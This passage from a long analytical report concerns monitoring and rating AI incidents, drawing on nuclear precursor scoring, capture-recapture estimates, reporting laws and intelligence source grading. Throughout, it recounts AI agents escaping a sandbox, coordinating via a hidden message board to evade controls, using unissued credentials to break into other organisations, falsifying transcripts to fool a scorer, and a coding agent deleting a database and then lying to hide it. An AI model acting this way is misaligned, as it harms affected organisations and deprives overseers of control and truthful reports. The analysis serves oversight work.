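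Most of these precursors are tendencies, whereas Grabo lists actions, so a monitor still has to work out what each tendency would look like in practice. Unauthorised resource acquisition is the easiest to use because the paper ties it to things that appear in logs, such as unexpected network connections and unusual permission requests. The July message board arguably belongs under manipulation, since the agents used it to coordinate on evading controls, but few people would think to look for it there.

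Some of the suggested evidence also has harmless explanations. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues treat a missing or inconsistent chain of thought as a sign of scheming, but a model can give an incomplete account of its reasoning without having a secret goal. They also count insecure code as goal misgeneralisation, citing an analysis that found vulnerabilities in about 12 per cent of more than 7,700 AI-generated files. As they acknowledge, models inherit flaws from the public code they learn from. A model would probably write some insecure code whatever its goals were.

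The framework then grades the danger from 0 to 5. "Production" means real use, as opposed to research or testing.

| Level | Conditions, in brief |
|---|---|
| 0, baseline | No indications anywhere |
| 1, low | Indications only in research or controlled evaluations |
| 2, medium | Isolated production incidents, or several research findings on the same indicator |
| 3, high | Several production incidents with a consistent pattern; two or more indicators in one system or context; indicators growing more frequent or sophisticated |
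| 4, severe | Widespread production incidents; three or more indicators in one case; strategic concealment; measurable harm. Or systems able to act autonomously outside their limits and undermine safety mechanisms |
| 5, emergency | Control fundamentally compromised, corrections ineffective and harm at scale. Or a system has autonomously pursued misaligned objectives, with cascading effects |

By this wording, the attack on Hugging Face could fit almost any level above zero. It began in a controlled evaluation, which suggests Level 1, but Level 1 excludes anything that shows up in the real world, and the attack reached Hugging Face's real servers. As an isolated incident, it fits Level 2 if a test that escapes counts as production. The agents took credentials they had not been given, coordinated to get around controls and tried to cheat on their test. Those are arguably three indicators in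 one case, which is more than Level 3 requires and meets one of the conditions for Level 4. Some agents also falsified parts of their transcripts, and others copied private code, so the case seems to meet Level 4's conditions on concealment and harm too.

It does not by itself amount to "widespread production incidents", the remaining condition in that group. Semicolons separate these conditions, and it is unclear whether a case must meet all of them or just one. Even Level 5 is arguable, since the agents acted autonomously, pursued an aim nobody intended and moved through the systems of several organisations. But "cascading" seems too strong a word for this, and OpenAI was still able to stop the runs.

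The first case that Tkeshelashvili and colleagues discuss has the same difficulty. In 2025 an AI coding agent, reportedly Replit's, deleted a live database despite repeated instructions to change nothing. It then created over 4,000 fake user records to hide the deletion and falsely claimed that the data could not be restored. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues call the case isolated and quickly contained, which sounds like Level 2, but they also find three indicators in it (deception, self-preservation and scheming), which sounds like Level 4.

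Part of the trouble is that the scale has two purposes. It is modelled partly on Britain's terrorism threat levels, which describe the general danger, and partly on a US schema that rates individual cyber incidents. If the levels describe the general danger, the 300 or so reports of misbehaving AI systems in July count towards the rating, and people can argue over whether 300 is "multiple" or "widespread". If the levels rate individual incidents, those reports don't affect the rating of the Hugging Face incident. IST seems to have used the scale this second way when it later put three of the summer's incidents at Level 2. The February paper did not state what the level was at the time.

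Two monitors could therefore agree on every fact and still report different levels. This is a serious defect in a scale meant to trigger responses, but stating which conditions are sufficient would fix it fairly easily. Until then, anyone reporting a level should also report which conditions they think the case meets.

### Scoring an event by what still stood in the way

Nuclear regulators choose which precursors to watch more exactly, by estimating how close each one came to an accident. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission set up its Accident Sequence Precursor programme in the summer of 1979, shortly after the accident at Three Mile Island, according to the National Academy of Engineering's *Accident Precursor Analysis and Management* (2004).

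The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program Summary Description* (2024) explains the scoring. Analysts take a risk model of the plant and change it to match what happened. In essence, they treat the parts that failed as failed and ask how likely the remaining protections were to fail too. For an event such as a loss of outside electricity, the score is the conditional core damage probability (CCDP):

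CCDP = P(core damage | the event and the failures that occurred)

Some faults come to light without any such event. An emergency generator might turn out to have been broken for three months when nobody needed it. For these, analysts calculate the increase in core damage probability (ΔCDP) over the period when the fault was present:

ΔCDP = P(core damage in that period | fault) − P(core damage in that period | no fault)

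Other things being equal, a generator that was broken for three months scores higher than one that was broken for a day.

The NRC normally treats an event as a precursor if it scores at least 1 in a million, and calls it "important" from 1 in 10,000 and "significant" from 1 in 1,000. It reports significant precursors to Congress. At the Catawba plant in 1996, a transformer shorted during a storm and cut off outside power. A breaker then kept one emergency generator from supplying its part of the plant for almost two and a half hours. The core was unharmed, but the event scored 2 in 1,000.

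For events that shut down a reactor, the cut-off can be higher at some plants, because the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) compares the event with a complete loss of certain cooling functions at the same plant. The NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report* (2025) excluded a transformer fire at Waterford that scored 6 in a million, because that plant's cut-off was 18 in a million, but included a loss of outside power at South Texas that scored only 4 in a million.

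Analysts also look for faults that overlapped. If one generator is broken for a month and its counterpart is out for maintenance on five of those days, the plant has much less protection on those five days. Readers could easily miss this if the two outages are reported separately. OpenAI had a similar overlap in late June, when agents had both a message board and administrator rights over the server that hosted it.

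Very few events turn out to be precursors. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Accident Sequence Precursors for Nuclear Reactors* says the programme evaluated 63,005 events and conditions from 1969 to 2005. Only 262 had a core-damage risk above 1 in a million, 26 were above 1 in 1,000 and three were above 1 in 10. According to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, plants submitted 165 event reports in 2024. Initial screening removed 141, and the year ended with ten precursors, one of which came from an inspection rather than an event report. Most of the screening uses simple written criteria, such as whether a safety system failed, so only the remaining events need detailed analysis.

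The scores are only as accurate as the models. According to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, not all of its models included earthquakes until December 2017, and as of 2024 most still left out fires or floods starting inside the plant. A model of OpenAI's test environment drawn up in April would probably have left out agents passing notes through a package server.

### Three barriers and a shared weakness

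AI developers have no public equivalent of the NRC's plant models, but the same arithmetic works with rough estimates. Imagine that an agent has escaped its sandbox, and that three barriers remain between it and a break-in at another company. Any one of them would be enough to stop it. A network filter fails to block the agent with probability 0.1, an automated monitor fails to stop the run with probability 0.2, and a daily check by staff comes too late or misses the problem with probability 0.5. If these failures are independent, the chance that all three occur is

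0.1 × 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.01, or 1 per cent.

But suppose that all three barriers rely on a label marking the run as an authorised hacking test. The filter allows more traffic because of the label, the monitor ignores behaviour that would otherwise set it off, and the staff expect to see something that looks like an attack. Let *s* be the probability that this shared weakness defeats all three barriers at once. To keep each barrier's overall failure rate *p* the same as before, its chance of failing for some separate reason has to fall to *q* = (*p* − *s*) ÷ (1 − *s*). Then

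P(all three fail) = *s* + (1 − *s*) × *q*₁ × *q*₂ × *q*₃

If *s* is 0.05, the three values of *q* are about 0.053, 0.158 and 0.474, and the total probability that all three barriers fail together is about 5.4 per cent. A shared weakness with a probability of only 0.02 would still raise the figure to 2.7 per cent. It can't exceed 10 per cent, because all three barriers can't fail together more often than the most reliable one fails.

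Each barrier in this example is as reliable as before, so a developer who tested them one at a time would find nothing wrong. Someone has to test the barriers together, or ask what they all depend on, to discover the shared weakness.

The NRC would class a 1 per cent chance of core damage as significant, but its cut-offs don't carry over to AI, where the harms differ and nobody has published good measurements of the barriers. A rough ranking by how many barriers are left is still possible. On 12 May, when an agent left a note asking for a missing file, most of the barriers to a break-in were still in place. By 26 June, when agents had administrator rights over a server that could reach the internet, few barriers remained.

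### Do small events predict large ones?

Counting incidents is much easier than scoring them, and safety specialists have argued for decades about how far to trust the counts. Herbert Heinrich, who worked for an American insurer, proposed in 1931 that for every accident causing a major injury there were 29 causing minor injuries and 300 causing none. Many safety managers concluded that reducing small accidents would reduce serious ones in proportion.

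Critics, including the safety engineer Fred Manuele, have objected that Heinrich's original records are not available to check, and that serious accidents often have different causes from minor ones. A campaign against slips and cut fingers may do nothing to prevent an explosion. An argument for the ratio is that small accidents can expose poor maintenance or supervision, which also contributes to large accidents.

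How far a count helps depends on what is being counted. If the types of precursor don't overlap, the expected number of serious incidents is

Σ (number of precursors of each type × probability that one of that type becomes serious)

Suppose a developer records 1,000 cases a year in which an agent ignores a formatting instruction, each with a 1 in a million chance of leading to a serious incident. It also records five cases in which an agent uses a login it was not given, each with a 1 in 50 chance. The formatting cases contribute 0.001 expected serious incidents a year and the login cases contribute 0.1. Eliminating every formatting case would cut the number of recorded cases by 99.5 per cent but the expected number of serious incidents by only about 1 per cent.

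Risk in the nuclear record is similarly concentrated in a few events. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) identified 74 precursors from 2015 to 2024, and two of them accounted for about 65 per cent of the total risk. The NRC found no statistically significant increase in precursors over the decade and took this as evidence that the industry's risk management was working. That inference is reasonable for precursors in general, but two cases in ten years are far too few to show whether the most dangerous kind is becoming more common. A steady total can also hide a shift towards more serious events, as it did in OpenAI's training run.

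Frequent small events are a good guide to rare large ones when they are early stages of the same chain of failures, and when the later barriers, the amount of use and the reporting rules stay about the same. Agents' attempts to reach the internet through the package server were such early stages. Most complaints about chatbots giving customers false information are not early stages of a break-in. Later barriers are the hardest of these conditions to hold constant in AI, because developers replace their models so often. A hundred failed attempts by one model may be reassuring about that model, but its successor may be able to get past the barrier that stopped them.

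## Collecting reports and estimating what is missing

A watch list only helps if someone reports what they see, and counts of reports are easy to misread because they mix three quantities:

reports = exposure × failure rate × reporting rate

Exposure is how much people use the system, the failure rate is the number of failures per use, and the reporting rate is the share of failures that somebody reports. If a coding agent draws twice as many reports this year as last year, but people used it three times as much and reported the same share of its failures, then its failure rate fell to two-thirds of last year's. The total number of failures still doubled, so a team that cleans up after the agent has twice the work.

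The same doubling of reports can mean very different things:

| Change in use | Change in the share reported | Failures per use |
|---|---|---|
| Tripled | None | Down by a third |
| Tripled | Doubled | Down by two-thirds |
| Tripled | Halved | Up by a third |
| None | None | Doubled |

The reporting rate is usually the hardest of the three to estimate. It probably rose after July 2026, because the attack on Hugging Face gave journalists, users and developers more reason to look for similar cases.

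### Press reports against a nearly complete record

Health agencies also undercount cases of disease, because many sick people never see a doctor. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) applies their methods to AI incidents. It sorts each type of incident into one of six phases, from "no evidenced occurrence" through "rapid expansion" to "rare and mitigated", so that officials can match their response to the phase even when the counts are poor.

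They then used self-driving cars as a test case for whether press coverage is enough to identify the phase. California requires every company testing these cars on public roads to report each collision within ten days and its total autonomous mileage once a year. The state's records should therefore be close to complete, and the mileage provides a measure of exposure. The AI Incident Database, which relies heavily on news stories, has neither advantage.

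From January 2019 to February 2025, the database recorded at most four self-driving incidents a month, while the state recorded up to 22 collisions. The correlation between the two monthly series was only 0.123, where 1 is a perfect linear relationship and 0 is none. Shifting one series by up to six months, to allow for late news stories, did not produce a statistically significant correlation either.

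Abraham and colleagues also gave each month a phase twice, once from each source. The phases matched in 15.3 per cent of months. Some matches would happen by luck, so they calculated Cohen's kappa, which measures how far two sets of labels agree beyond chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

The two sources would have agreed 9.7 per cent of the time by chance, given how often each phase appeared in each source. Kappa is therefore (0.153 − 0.097) ÷ (1 − 0.097), or 0.062, where 1 is perfect agreement and random labelling scores about 0. Someone who watched only the database would have learned almost nothing about the phase in the state's records.

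This may make the database look slightly worse than it is. It had no incidents in 54 per cent of the months, while the state had collisions in every month, so the phases could have matched at most 46 per cent of the time. Kappa here compares monthly labels rather than individual events, so it doesn't measure what share of collisions the database contains. Abraham and colleagues give the shared period as 85 months, but their stated dates cover only 74, so the exact figures need checking. The weak correlation still supports the same conclusion, and it doesn't depend on the phase labels.

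The number of incidents stayed roughly flat from December 2020 to November 2024, while incidents per million miles seemed to fall. Abraham and colleagues take this as a sign that growth in driving, rather than worsening safety, explains the number of incidents. That may be right, but the fall had a p-value of 0.274, which means that if the true rate had been constant, random variation would have produced a trend at least this strong about 27 per cent of the time.

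They conclude that experts should assign the phases, using the database as one input. As a demonstration, they read the news reports and picked out Waymo's arrival in California in 2016, and Cruise's arrival in 2022 and departure in 2023. Two of these three events coincided with important shifts in the state's records, but they had analysed those records themselves, so this was not a blind test.

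AI agents have no public measure of use equivalent to mileage for cars. The number of runs would be a natural substitute, and developers have that number. OpenAI said it reviewed "millions" of runs after July, which is the right kind of figure but too vague for calculating an incident rate.

### Searching social media for incidents

News coverage is especially likely to miss cases where an agent deletes someone's files or lies about finishing a job, because few of them make a good story. In *Scheming in the wild*, Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026) looked for such cases on X (formerly Twitter), where users often post screenshots of what an AI system did. Their search covered scheming and related behaviour, such as openly ignoring an instruction.

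They collected posts from 12 October 2025 to 12 March 2026 that mentioned AI, contained a word suggesting scheming or alarm, and included an image or a link to a chat. Language models did most of the sorting:

| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Posts collected | 3,391,950 |
| Posts that a cheap model kept as possibly relevant | 183,420 |
| Posts that Claude Opus 4.6 scored at 5 or more out of 9 | 895 |
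| Separate incidents after merging duplicates | 698 |

To check the scoring, two experts rated 52 of the posts by hand. Shaffer Shane and colleagues measured agreement using a version of kappa that counts large disagreements more heavily than small ones. Agreement was 0.70 between the two experts and 0.77 between Claude Opus 4.6 and the experts' consensus. The team chose that model because it did best of nine on the same 52 posts, so its score is probably slightly inflated.

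A test on 52 posts also provides little evidence about false alarms among 183,420. Fewer than 1 in 200 of those posts reached a score of 5. If the model wrongly passed 1 harmless post in 400, it would produce about 460 false reports, or roughly half of the 895. To try to prevent this, the team instructed the model to choose the lower score when unsure and to treat doubtful cases as ordinary errors.

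Of the 698 incidents, 516 scored exactly 5, the minimum needed to qualify. The scoring guide allows a 5 when the evidence is partial, the behaviour is minor or there are some doubts about credibility. Requiring a 6 would have cut the total to 182. People read the incidents with particularly high scores or behaviours of special interest, and researched the background of some. They did not investigate all 698, so some could rest on faked screenshots.

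The highest-scoring case has better support than most. An agent offered code to matplotlib, widely used software for drawing charts. When the volunteer who maintained it rejected the code, the agent published a blog post attacking him. The volunteer wrote his own account, and the agent's owner later shared the agent's instructions, which did not explicitly ask for such behaviour.

Incidents rose from 65 in the first month to 319 in the last, a factor of 4.9. Posts that passed the first screening rose by a factor of only 1.7, so more talk about scheming is unlikely to explain the whole increase. Adjusting for the growth in posts leaves a factor of about 2.9 (4.9 divided by 1.7). Shaffer Shane and colleagues acknowledge that the models' behaviour may have changed, people may have used agents more, or users may have started posting better evidence. If use of agents roughly tripled between those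 months, the failure rate could have stayed the same.

The last month averaged 10.0 incidents a day. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, where all three researchers work, reported only slightly more for the summer, at 11.3 a day. If the centre was still counting in the same way, part of July's "record surge" was a return to earlier levels after a quieter spring.

This method depends on a user noticing something and posting it. It found no cases of sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does badly on a test, because ordinary users don't run such tests. It would also have missed the notes that OpenAI's agents left on a package server in May, since no customer could see them.

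### Estimating the incidents on no list

Two incomplete lists of incidents can be used to estimate how many are on neither. Biologists use the same method, called capture-recapture, to estimate fish populations. They mark the fish in one catch, release them, and see what share of a second catch is marked.

Imagine a list of 60 incidents and another of 40, with 12 in common. The first list contains 12 of the second list's 40 incidents, or 30 per cent. If it also contains 30 per cent of all incidents, there must be 60 ÷ 0.3, or 200. In general:

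estimated total = (size of list 1 × size of list 2) ÷ number in common

The lists together contain 60 + 40 − 12 = 88 different incidents. Subtracting these from the estimated total of 200 leaves about 112 that are on neither list. The estimate is rough because only 12 incidents are on both lists. A standard correction for small samples gives a total of about 191, with a 95 per cent interval from about 120 to 265.

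The method assumes that being on one list doesn't make an incident more likely to be on the other. Databases that draw on the same news stories break this assumption. Suppose 200 incidents occurred, only 80 made the news, and both lists draw only on the news. The list of 60 contains three-quarters of those 80 incidents, so it should contain about three-quarters of the other list's 40, or 30. The formula then gives 60 × 40 ÷ 30 = 80, which is a good estimate of how many incidents made the news but far below the 200 that occurred.

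Other mistakes make the estimate too high. If the person comparing the lists recognises only eight of the 12 shared incidents, the formula gives 300. This could easily happen when one list names the AI product and the other names the victim. Lists that cover different kinds of incidents, such as company disclosures and users' complaints, also tend to overlap too little.

The AI Incident Database and the OECD's monitor are a poor pair for estimating how many incidents are missing, because both rely on the press. Comparing either one with incidents from X would be better, although widely shared posts can become news stories. When lists share sources and the matching is careful, the estimate is safest treated as a rough minimum.

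### How long incidents stay hidden

An incident may take time to appear on a list. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, reported in September 2026 that Anthropic and Meta had disclosed cases in which their AI systems gained unauthorised access to other organisations' live systems. Anthropic's disclosure, on 30 July, concerned three organisations that its models had broken into during badly configured tests dating back to April, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026).

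| Incident | When it happened | When the developer's role became public | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack on Hugging Face | 11 July 2026 | 21 July 2026 | 10 days |
| Earliest of Anthropic's test breaches | April 2026 | 30 July 2026 | 3 to 4 months |
| OpenAI's agents on the German wiki DSEwiki | May 2026 | Early September 2026 | 3 to 4 months |
| Earliest in OpenAI's September batch | October 2025 | 16 September 2026 | About 11 months |

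Each gap includes a detection delay, before the developer finds out, and a disclosure delay, before it tells the public. In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI took nine days to learn that its agents were responsible and one more day to announce it. If OpenAI had known about the DSEwiki posts for weeks, as anonymous sources claimed, at least part of the gap in that case was a disclosure delay. Better monitoring shortens detection delays, while reporting deadlines mainly shorten disclosure delays.

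The true average is probably longer than the average of these four cases, because the incidents that take longest to come out are still hidden. For the same reason, a chart of incidents usually shows too few in the most recent months. Health agencies correct for this with a method called nowcasting. If a quarter of incidents typically become public within a month, and five are known from last month, there were probably about 20 in all.

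The correction for reporting delays has to suit the type of incident. Abraham and colleagues found a mean delay of 170 days for self-driving incidents in the AI Incident Database, but a median of one day for deepfakes after 2021. There are still too few dated cases of AI agents breaking into systems during tests to estimate the pattern of delays well.

A company's silence is even harder to interpret. In late July, KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* noted that only OpenAI and Anthropic had publicly disclosed containment failures, and that Google DeepMind, Meta and others might have had them too. A company with no duty to disclose could well stay silent whether or not it had a failure, so its silence has a likelihood ratio close to 1.

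### What developers must report

The European Union, California and New York have passed laws that impose reporting duties on developers of the most capable models. New York's law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

| | EU AI Act and code of practice | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who receives the report | The EU's AI Office and, as appropriate, national authorities | Governor's Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services |
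| Deadline | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours after the developer has good reason to believe that an incident occurred |
| Imminent risk of death or serious injury | No separate deadline in the list below | 24 hours, to a suitable authority such as the police | 24 hours, to a suitable authority such as the police |

Article 55 of the EU Act, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces, requires developers to report serious incidents "without undue delay". Steptoe's *EU AI Act Decoded* (2024) summarises what counts:

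- A death or serious harm to someone's health.
- Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure.
- A breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights.
- Serious harm to property or the environment.

Developers can show that they comply by following a code of practice, which sets the reporting deadlines. According to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, they have 2 days to report disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death and 15 for the other harms. They then send updates every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident.

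The Act's reach into a developer's own testing is less clear. The European Commission's *Recital 115* refers to incidents caused by "the development or use of the model", but IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act* points out that the Act excludes models used for research or development before they go on the market. The July attack involved both an unreleased research model and a public one. OpenAI did notify the EU authorities, according to GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*.

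California's law, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), covers four kinds of "critical safety incident":

- Someone accesses, alters or steals a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves) without permission, and this results in death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm. The law defines such a risk as one of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident.
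- The developer loses control of a model and this causes death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to subvert controls and so materially raises catastrophic risk, except in an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior".

At a hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow of the Office of Emergency Services said that the attack on Hugging Face "did not meet the threshold". Mission Local quotes that conclusion without his reasons, but most of it follows from the definition. No one has reported deaths, injuries or damage anywhere near $1 billion from the attack, which rules out the first three kinds.

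The fourth is more debatable. Some of the agents had falsified their transcripts to fool the scorer they expected. KQED reported that the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running, but the exclusion covers only evaluations designed to elicit deception of the developer, and OpenAI's was designed to elicit hacking. A lawyer could reasonably argue that the exclusion didn't apply. The state would still have had to decide that the deception showed a materially increased risk of catastrophe, and reasonable people could disagree about that.

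According to a press release on the California State Senate website, an earlier version of the bill would have required reports of "major cyber-attacks, or loss of model control". As *What SB 53, California’s new AI law, does* notes, amendments then limited the loss-of-control category to cases that result in death or bodily injury.

New York's definition, in the New York State Senate's *Section 1420* (2026), is the same, so the July attack would probably fall below its threshold too. The main difference is how quickly developers must report. Under the New York State Senate's *Section 1422* (2026), they have 72 hours from when they decide that an incident has occurred, or learn enough to reasonably believe so. The state could ask for more later, because Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1429* (2026) lets the new office consider additional reporting requirements.

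In both states, the deadline depends on when the developer finds out. If a developer doesn't notice a breach for 90 days, the report would be due by day 105 in California and by about day 93 in New York. Neither deadline shortens the 90 days before discovery, which make up most of the delay.

Outside monitors would see little of these reports. Both states exempt them from public records requests and will publish only anonymised yearly summaries, starting in 2027 in California and 2028 in New York.

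### The argument over wider duties

In its brief of 18 September, the AI policy research organisation GovAI recommends that governments require developers to report near misses, including those in training, testing and internal use. It also recommends that outsiders investigate the most serious events. Developers would have to preserve specified data, make it easier to trace an agent to whoever runs it, and plan repairs. Officials would follow up on those repairs, and the lessons would be shared across the industry. GovAI also proposes trying out safe harbours, which would legally protect companies that report early and candidly.

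Better tracing would have helped in July, when Hugging Face could describe its attackers but didn't know whose they were. The benefit of a duty to report near misses is less certain. It might have brought the May sighting of the agents' message board to a regulator's attention, but the regulator might have seen no more significance in it than OpenAI did.

Some officials prefer narrower duties. A spokesperson for California's Office of Emergency Services told Mission Local that SB 53 "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". New York Governor Kathy Hochul objected that the original RAISE bill would impose broad obligations "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). These concerns are reasonable because even an agent that tries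 a blocked connection could in principle have caused harm. With millions of runs, a small office might receive thousands of such reports and overlook the important ones.

A wider reporting duty can also discourage developers from looking for problems, because they would have to report what they find and the report may be used against them, as happened to OpenAI in California's lawsuit. IAPS's *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* suggests safe harbours because developers may be reluctant to disclose anything that increases their legal exposure. The protection would need limits, since promising not to use a report against the company that filed it is much easier to defend than excusing the company for the incident itself.

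The objection about specificity is easier to answer. A law could list particular precursors, such as an agent using credentials that nobody gave it, instead of asking for reports of everything that "could have caused harm". An engineer can recognise that kind of event without guessing what might have followed. That example would have covered the OpenAI agents that used strangers' login tokens on Hugging Face in May.

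### Aviation's confidential reports

American aviation collects reports of many near misses through a voluntary system, which grew out of a failure to share a warning between airlines. On 1 December 1974, TWA Flight 514 hit a mountain in Virginia while approaching Washington's Dulles airport, killing all 92 people on board. About six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same approach and narrowly missed the same high ground. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning didn't reach TWA's.

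The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, then set up the Aviation Safety Reporting System. NASA has run it since 1976 and has no power to punish pilots. Pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and cabin crew can send reports, and NASA removes identifying details before sharing them. Someone who breaks a rule unintentionally and reports it within ten days can usually avoid a fine or licence suspension. Exceptions include crimes and accidents, and the FAA can still record the violation.

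Wei and Heim studied nine reporting systems in safety-critical industries. Among other design choices, they discuss whether a regulator should run the system and how to combine mandatory and voluntary reports. California and New York send reports to government offices that can pass them on to other authorities. A separate body that collects near misses and can't penalise anyone would play a role equivalent to NASA's. Future of Life Institute's *Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) describes an existing agreement among developers, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, to exchange information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. It reports that the details of how they use the agreement are unclear.

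NASA's voluntary reports are mainly useful for revealing hazards that others can then look for. NASA warns that they can't show how common a hazard is, because no one knows what share of events people report. A confidential system for AI could reveal hazards in the same way, but it would have the same limit.

Confidentiality would also be harder to provide. A pilot who reports a mistake mainly needs protection from the regulator, while an engineer at an AI company may need it from their employer. SB 53 has some protections for employees who report risks. Even with names removed, though, the details of an incident can identify the company. Thousands of pilots might have made a given mistake on a given approach, but only a few companies could have had 1,200 agents sharing a message board during a hacking test.

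## Weighing reports that disagree

More reports also mean more disagreements, such as the one over how OpenAI handled its agents' posts on the German wiki. Siding with whoever seems more trustworthy overall is a poor way to settle them, because the less reliable source can still be right about the point in dispute.

### Rating the source and the claim

Intelligence officers rate the source and the claim separately. British naval intelligence developed the usual scale, the Admiralty code, during the Second World War, and NATO later adopted it. *A Dynamic Logic for Information Evaluation in Intelligence* (2024) describes it as a six-by-six scale for the reliability of the source and the credibility of the message. A report marked B3 comes from a usually reliable source and is possibly true.

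| Source | Meaning | Claim | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Completely reliable | 1 | Confirmed by other sources |
| B | Usually reliable | 2 | Probably true |
| C | Fairly reliable | 3 | Possibly true |
| D | Not usually reliable | 4 | Doubtful |
| E | Unreliable | 5 | Improbable |
| F | Cannot be judged | 6 | Cannot be judged |

F and 6 mean the officer has no basis for a judgement, which is different from a low rating. An engineer sending their first warning starts at F, however honest they are.

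Older NATO guidance gives a rating of 5 to a claim that contradicts earlier information or differs markedly from an established pattern. This is a problem for early warning because the first report of something new often does both. In mid-May, a report that OpenAI's isolated agents were leaving each other notes would have contradicted what the company believed about its sandboxes, so an officer following the guidance might well have given it a 5. Such a rating is a reason to check the claim rather than discard it.

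In the dispute over the wiki, readers who can't identify Reuters' two anonymous sources would have to rate them F, although the journalists who spoke to them could give a more informed rating. OpenAI's rating should depend on the subject, because the company is probably a better source on when an alert went off than on whether its staff responded well.

Officers are supposed to choose the letter and the number independently, but researchers found in 1968 that they mostly chose matching pairs, such as A1, B2 or C3. People also interpret the finished codes inconsistently. In a 1975 experiment, US Army captains used reports with different codes to choose which of two camps was more likely to be attacked. They also separately assigned a probability to each code. In about a third of cases, a captain's probabilities contradicted his choice or were the same for both codes.

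Seventy-four Canadian and British analysts compared an improbable claim from a completely reliable source (A5) with a confirmed claim from an unreliable one (E1). They rated the E1 claim more likely to be accurate but the A5 claim more trustworthy, so the wording of the question changed which report they rated higher. A monitor who passes on a code should therefore add a sentence explaining it, and preferably a rough likelihood ratio.

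### Are the reports independent?

Suppose the prior probability of an incident is 1 per cent, or odds of 1 to 99, and two reports arrive, each with a likelihood ratio of 10 when taken alone. If the reports are independent, Bayes' rule multiplies the odds by 100, giving 100 to 99, or a probability of about 50 per cent. If the second reporter copied the first, the second report would have arrived whether or not the claim was true. Its likelihood ratio is 1, and the probability stays at the roughly 9 per cent given by the first report.

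A monitor often suspects, but doesn't know, that one reporter copied another. Suppose a reporter working alone would report a real incident 50 per cent of the time and a nonexistent one 5 per cent of the time, which gives a likelihood ratio of 10. Suppose also that anyone who copies always repeats the first report.

| Chance that the second report is a copy | Probability of an incident after both reports |
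|---|---|
| 0% | 50% |
| 10% | 28% |
| 50% | 13% |
| 100% | 9% |

Even a 10 per cent chance that the second reporter copied the first nearly halves the answer. When there is no incident, two people seldom make the same mistake independently, so most second false reports are copies.

American intelligence agencies made this mistake about Iraq. In October 2002 they judged with "high confidence" that Iraq had biological weapons, partly because they believed it was producing them in mobile plants. Iraq had no such weapons. The WMD Commission's *Case Study*, part of an inquiry ordered by the US president, found that nearly all the evidence for the plants came from one Iraqi chemical engineer, code-named Curveball, who had made it up.

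A foreign intelligence service questioned Curveball and refused to give the Americans direct access to him. Between January 2000 and September 2001, the US Defense Department's human intelligence service circulated almost 100 reports of what he said. An analyst who treated 100 reports as independent and gave each a likelihood ratio of only 1.1 would multiply the odds by nearly 14,000. Nobody seems to have done this calculation, but the WMD Commission noticed a similar effect in the president's daily briefings, where steady reports from one source could look like confirmation.

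The October estimate cited multiple sources for the mobile plants. Three other people had mentioned mobile facilities, but each had given only one report. The Defense Department had already warned that one of the three was a fabricator, but it had not recalled his report, so analysts used it again. Another took back his story after the war.

Some of the corroboration also had little to do with the disputed claim. A CIA manager who doubted Curveball argued that the supporting evidence showed only that he had been to a particular site, not that he knew of any weapons work there. She also thought he could have got some of his information from public sources. A fabricator can get such details right almost as often as a real witness, so the details have a likelihood ratio close to 1. The same is true of correct team and model names in an anonymous post about an AI company.

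Officials had also confused the reliability of a source with the credibility of a claim. The estimate called Curveball "credible", apparently meaning that his account was technically plausible, but the WMD Commission thought that a lay reader would take this to mean he was reliable. The Defense Department's collectors believed that a source was validated if analysts found the information credible, which in Admiralty terms means using the information's number to choose the source's letter.

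A warning about Curveball seemed unimportant because the dependence on him alone was so well hidden. In autumn 2002, a representative of the foreign service told a CIA division chief that Curveball might be a fabricator. The division chief told the WMD Commission that he passed this on but thought it "no big deal", because he assumed that other reporting supported the same conclusion. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Intelligence Analysts Whiffed on a ‘Curveball’*, the commission also found that Curveball influenced assessments even on subjects where he claimed no inside knowledge.

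Several reports can also depend on the same document. The CIA had three reports from a foreign service about an Iraqi attempt to buy uranium from Niger, and it eventually concluded that they were based on forged papers. One paper mentioned a meeting on "Wednesday, July 7, 2000", but that date was a Friday. The US embassy in Rome had received copies in October 2002, but the CIA did not properly examine them until months later. Asking to see the original is often the quickest way to find out how many independent sources there are.

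METR and OpenAI also relied on each other for their accounts of the July break-in. METR worked from transcripts and messages that OpenAI supplied, and OpenAI drew on METR's investigation for its own report. Their agreement about what an agent did is therefore weaker confirmation than it looks. The date when the agents lost access to Hugging Face is better supported, because Hugging Face says it locked them out on 13 July and the agents' transcripts point to the same date.

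### Comparing explanations side by side

Several independent reports may still fit more than one explanation. Richards Heuer, a CIA veteran, developed the analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH) to reduce confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes. Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019), in *The “analysis of competing hypotheses” in intelligence analysis*, describe a procedure along these lines:

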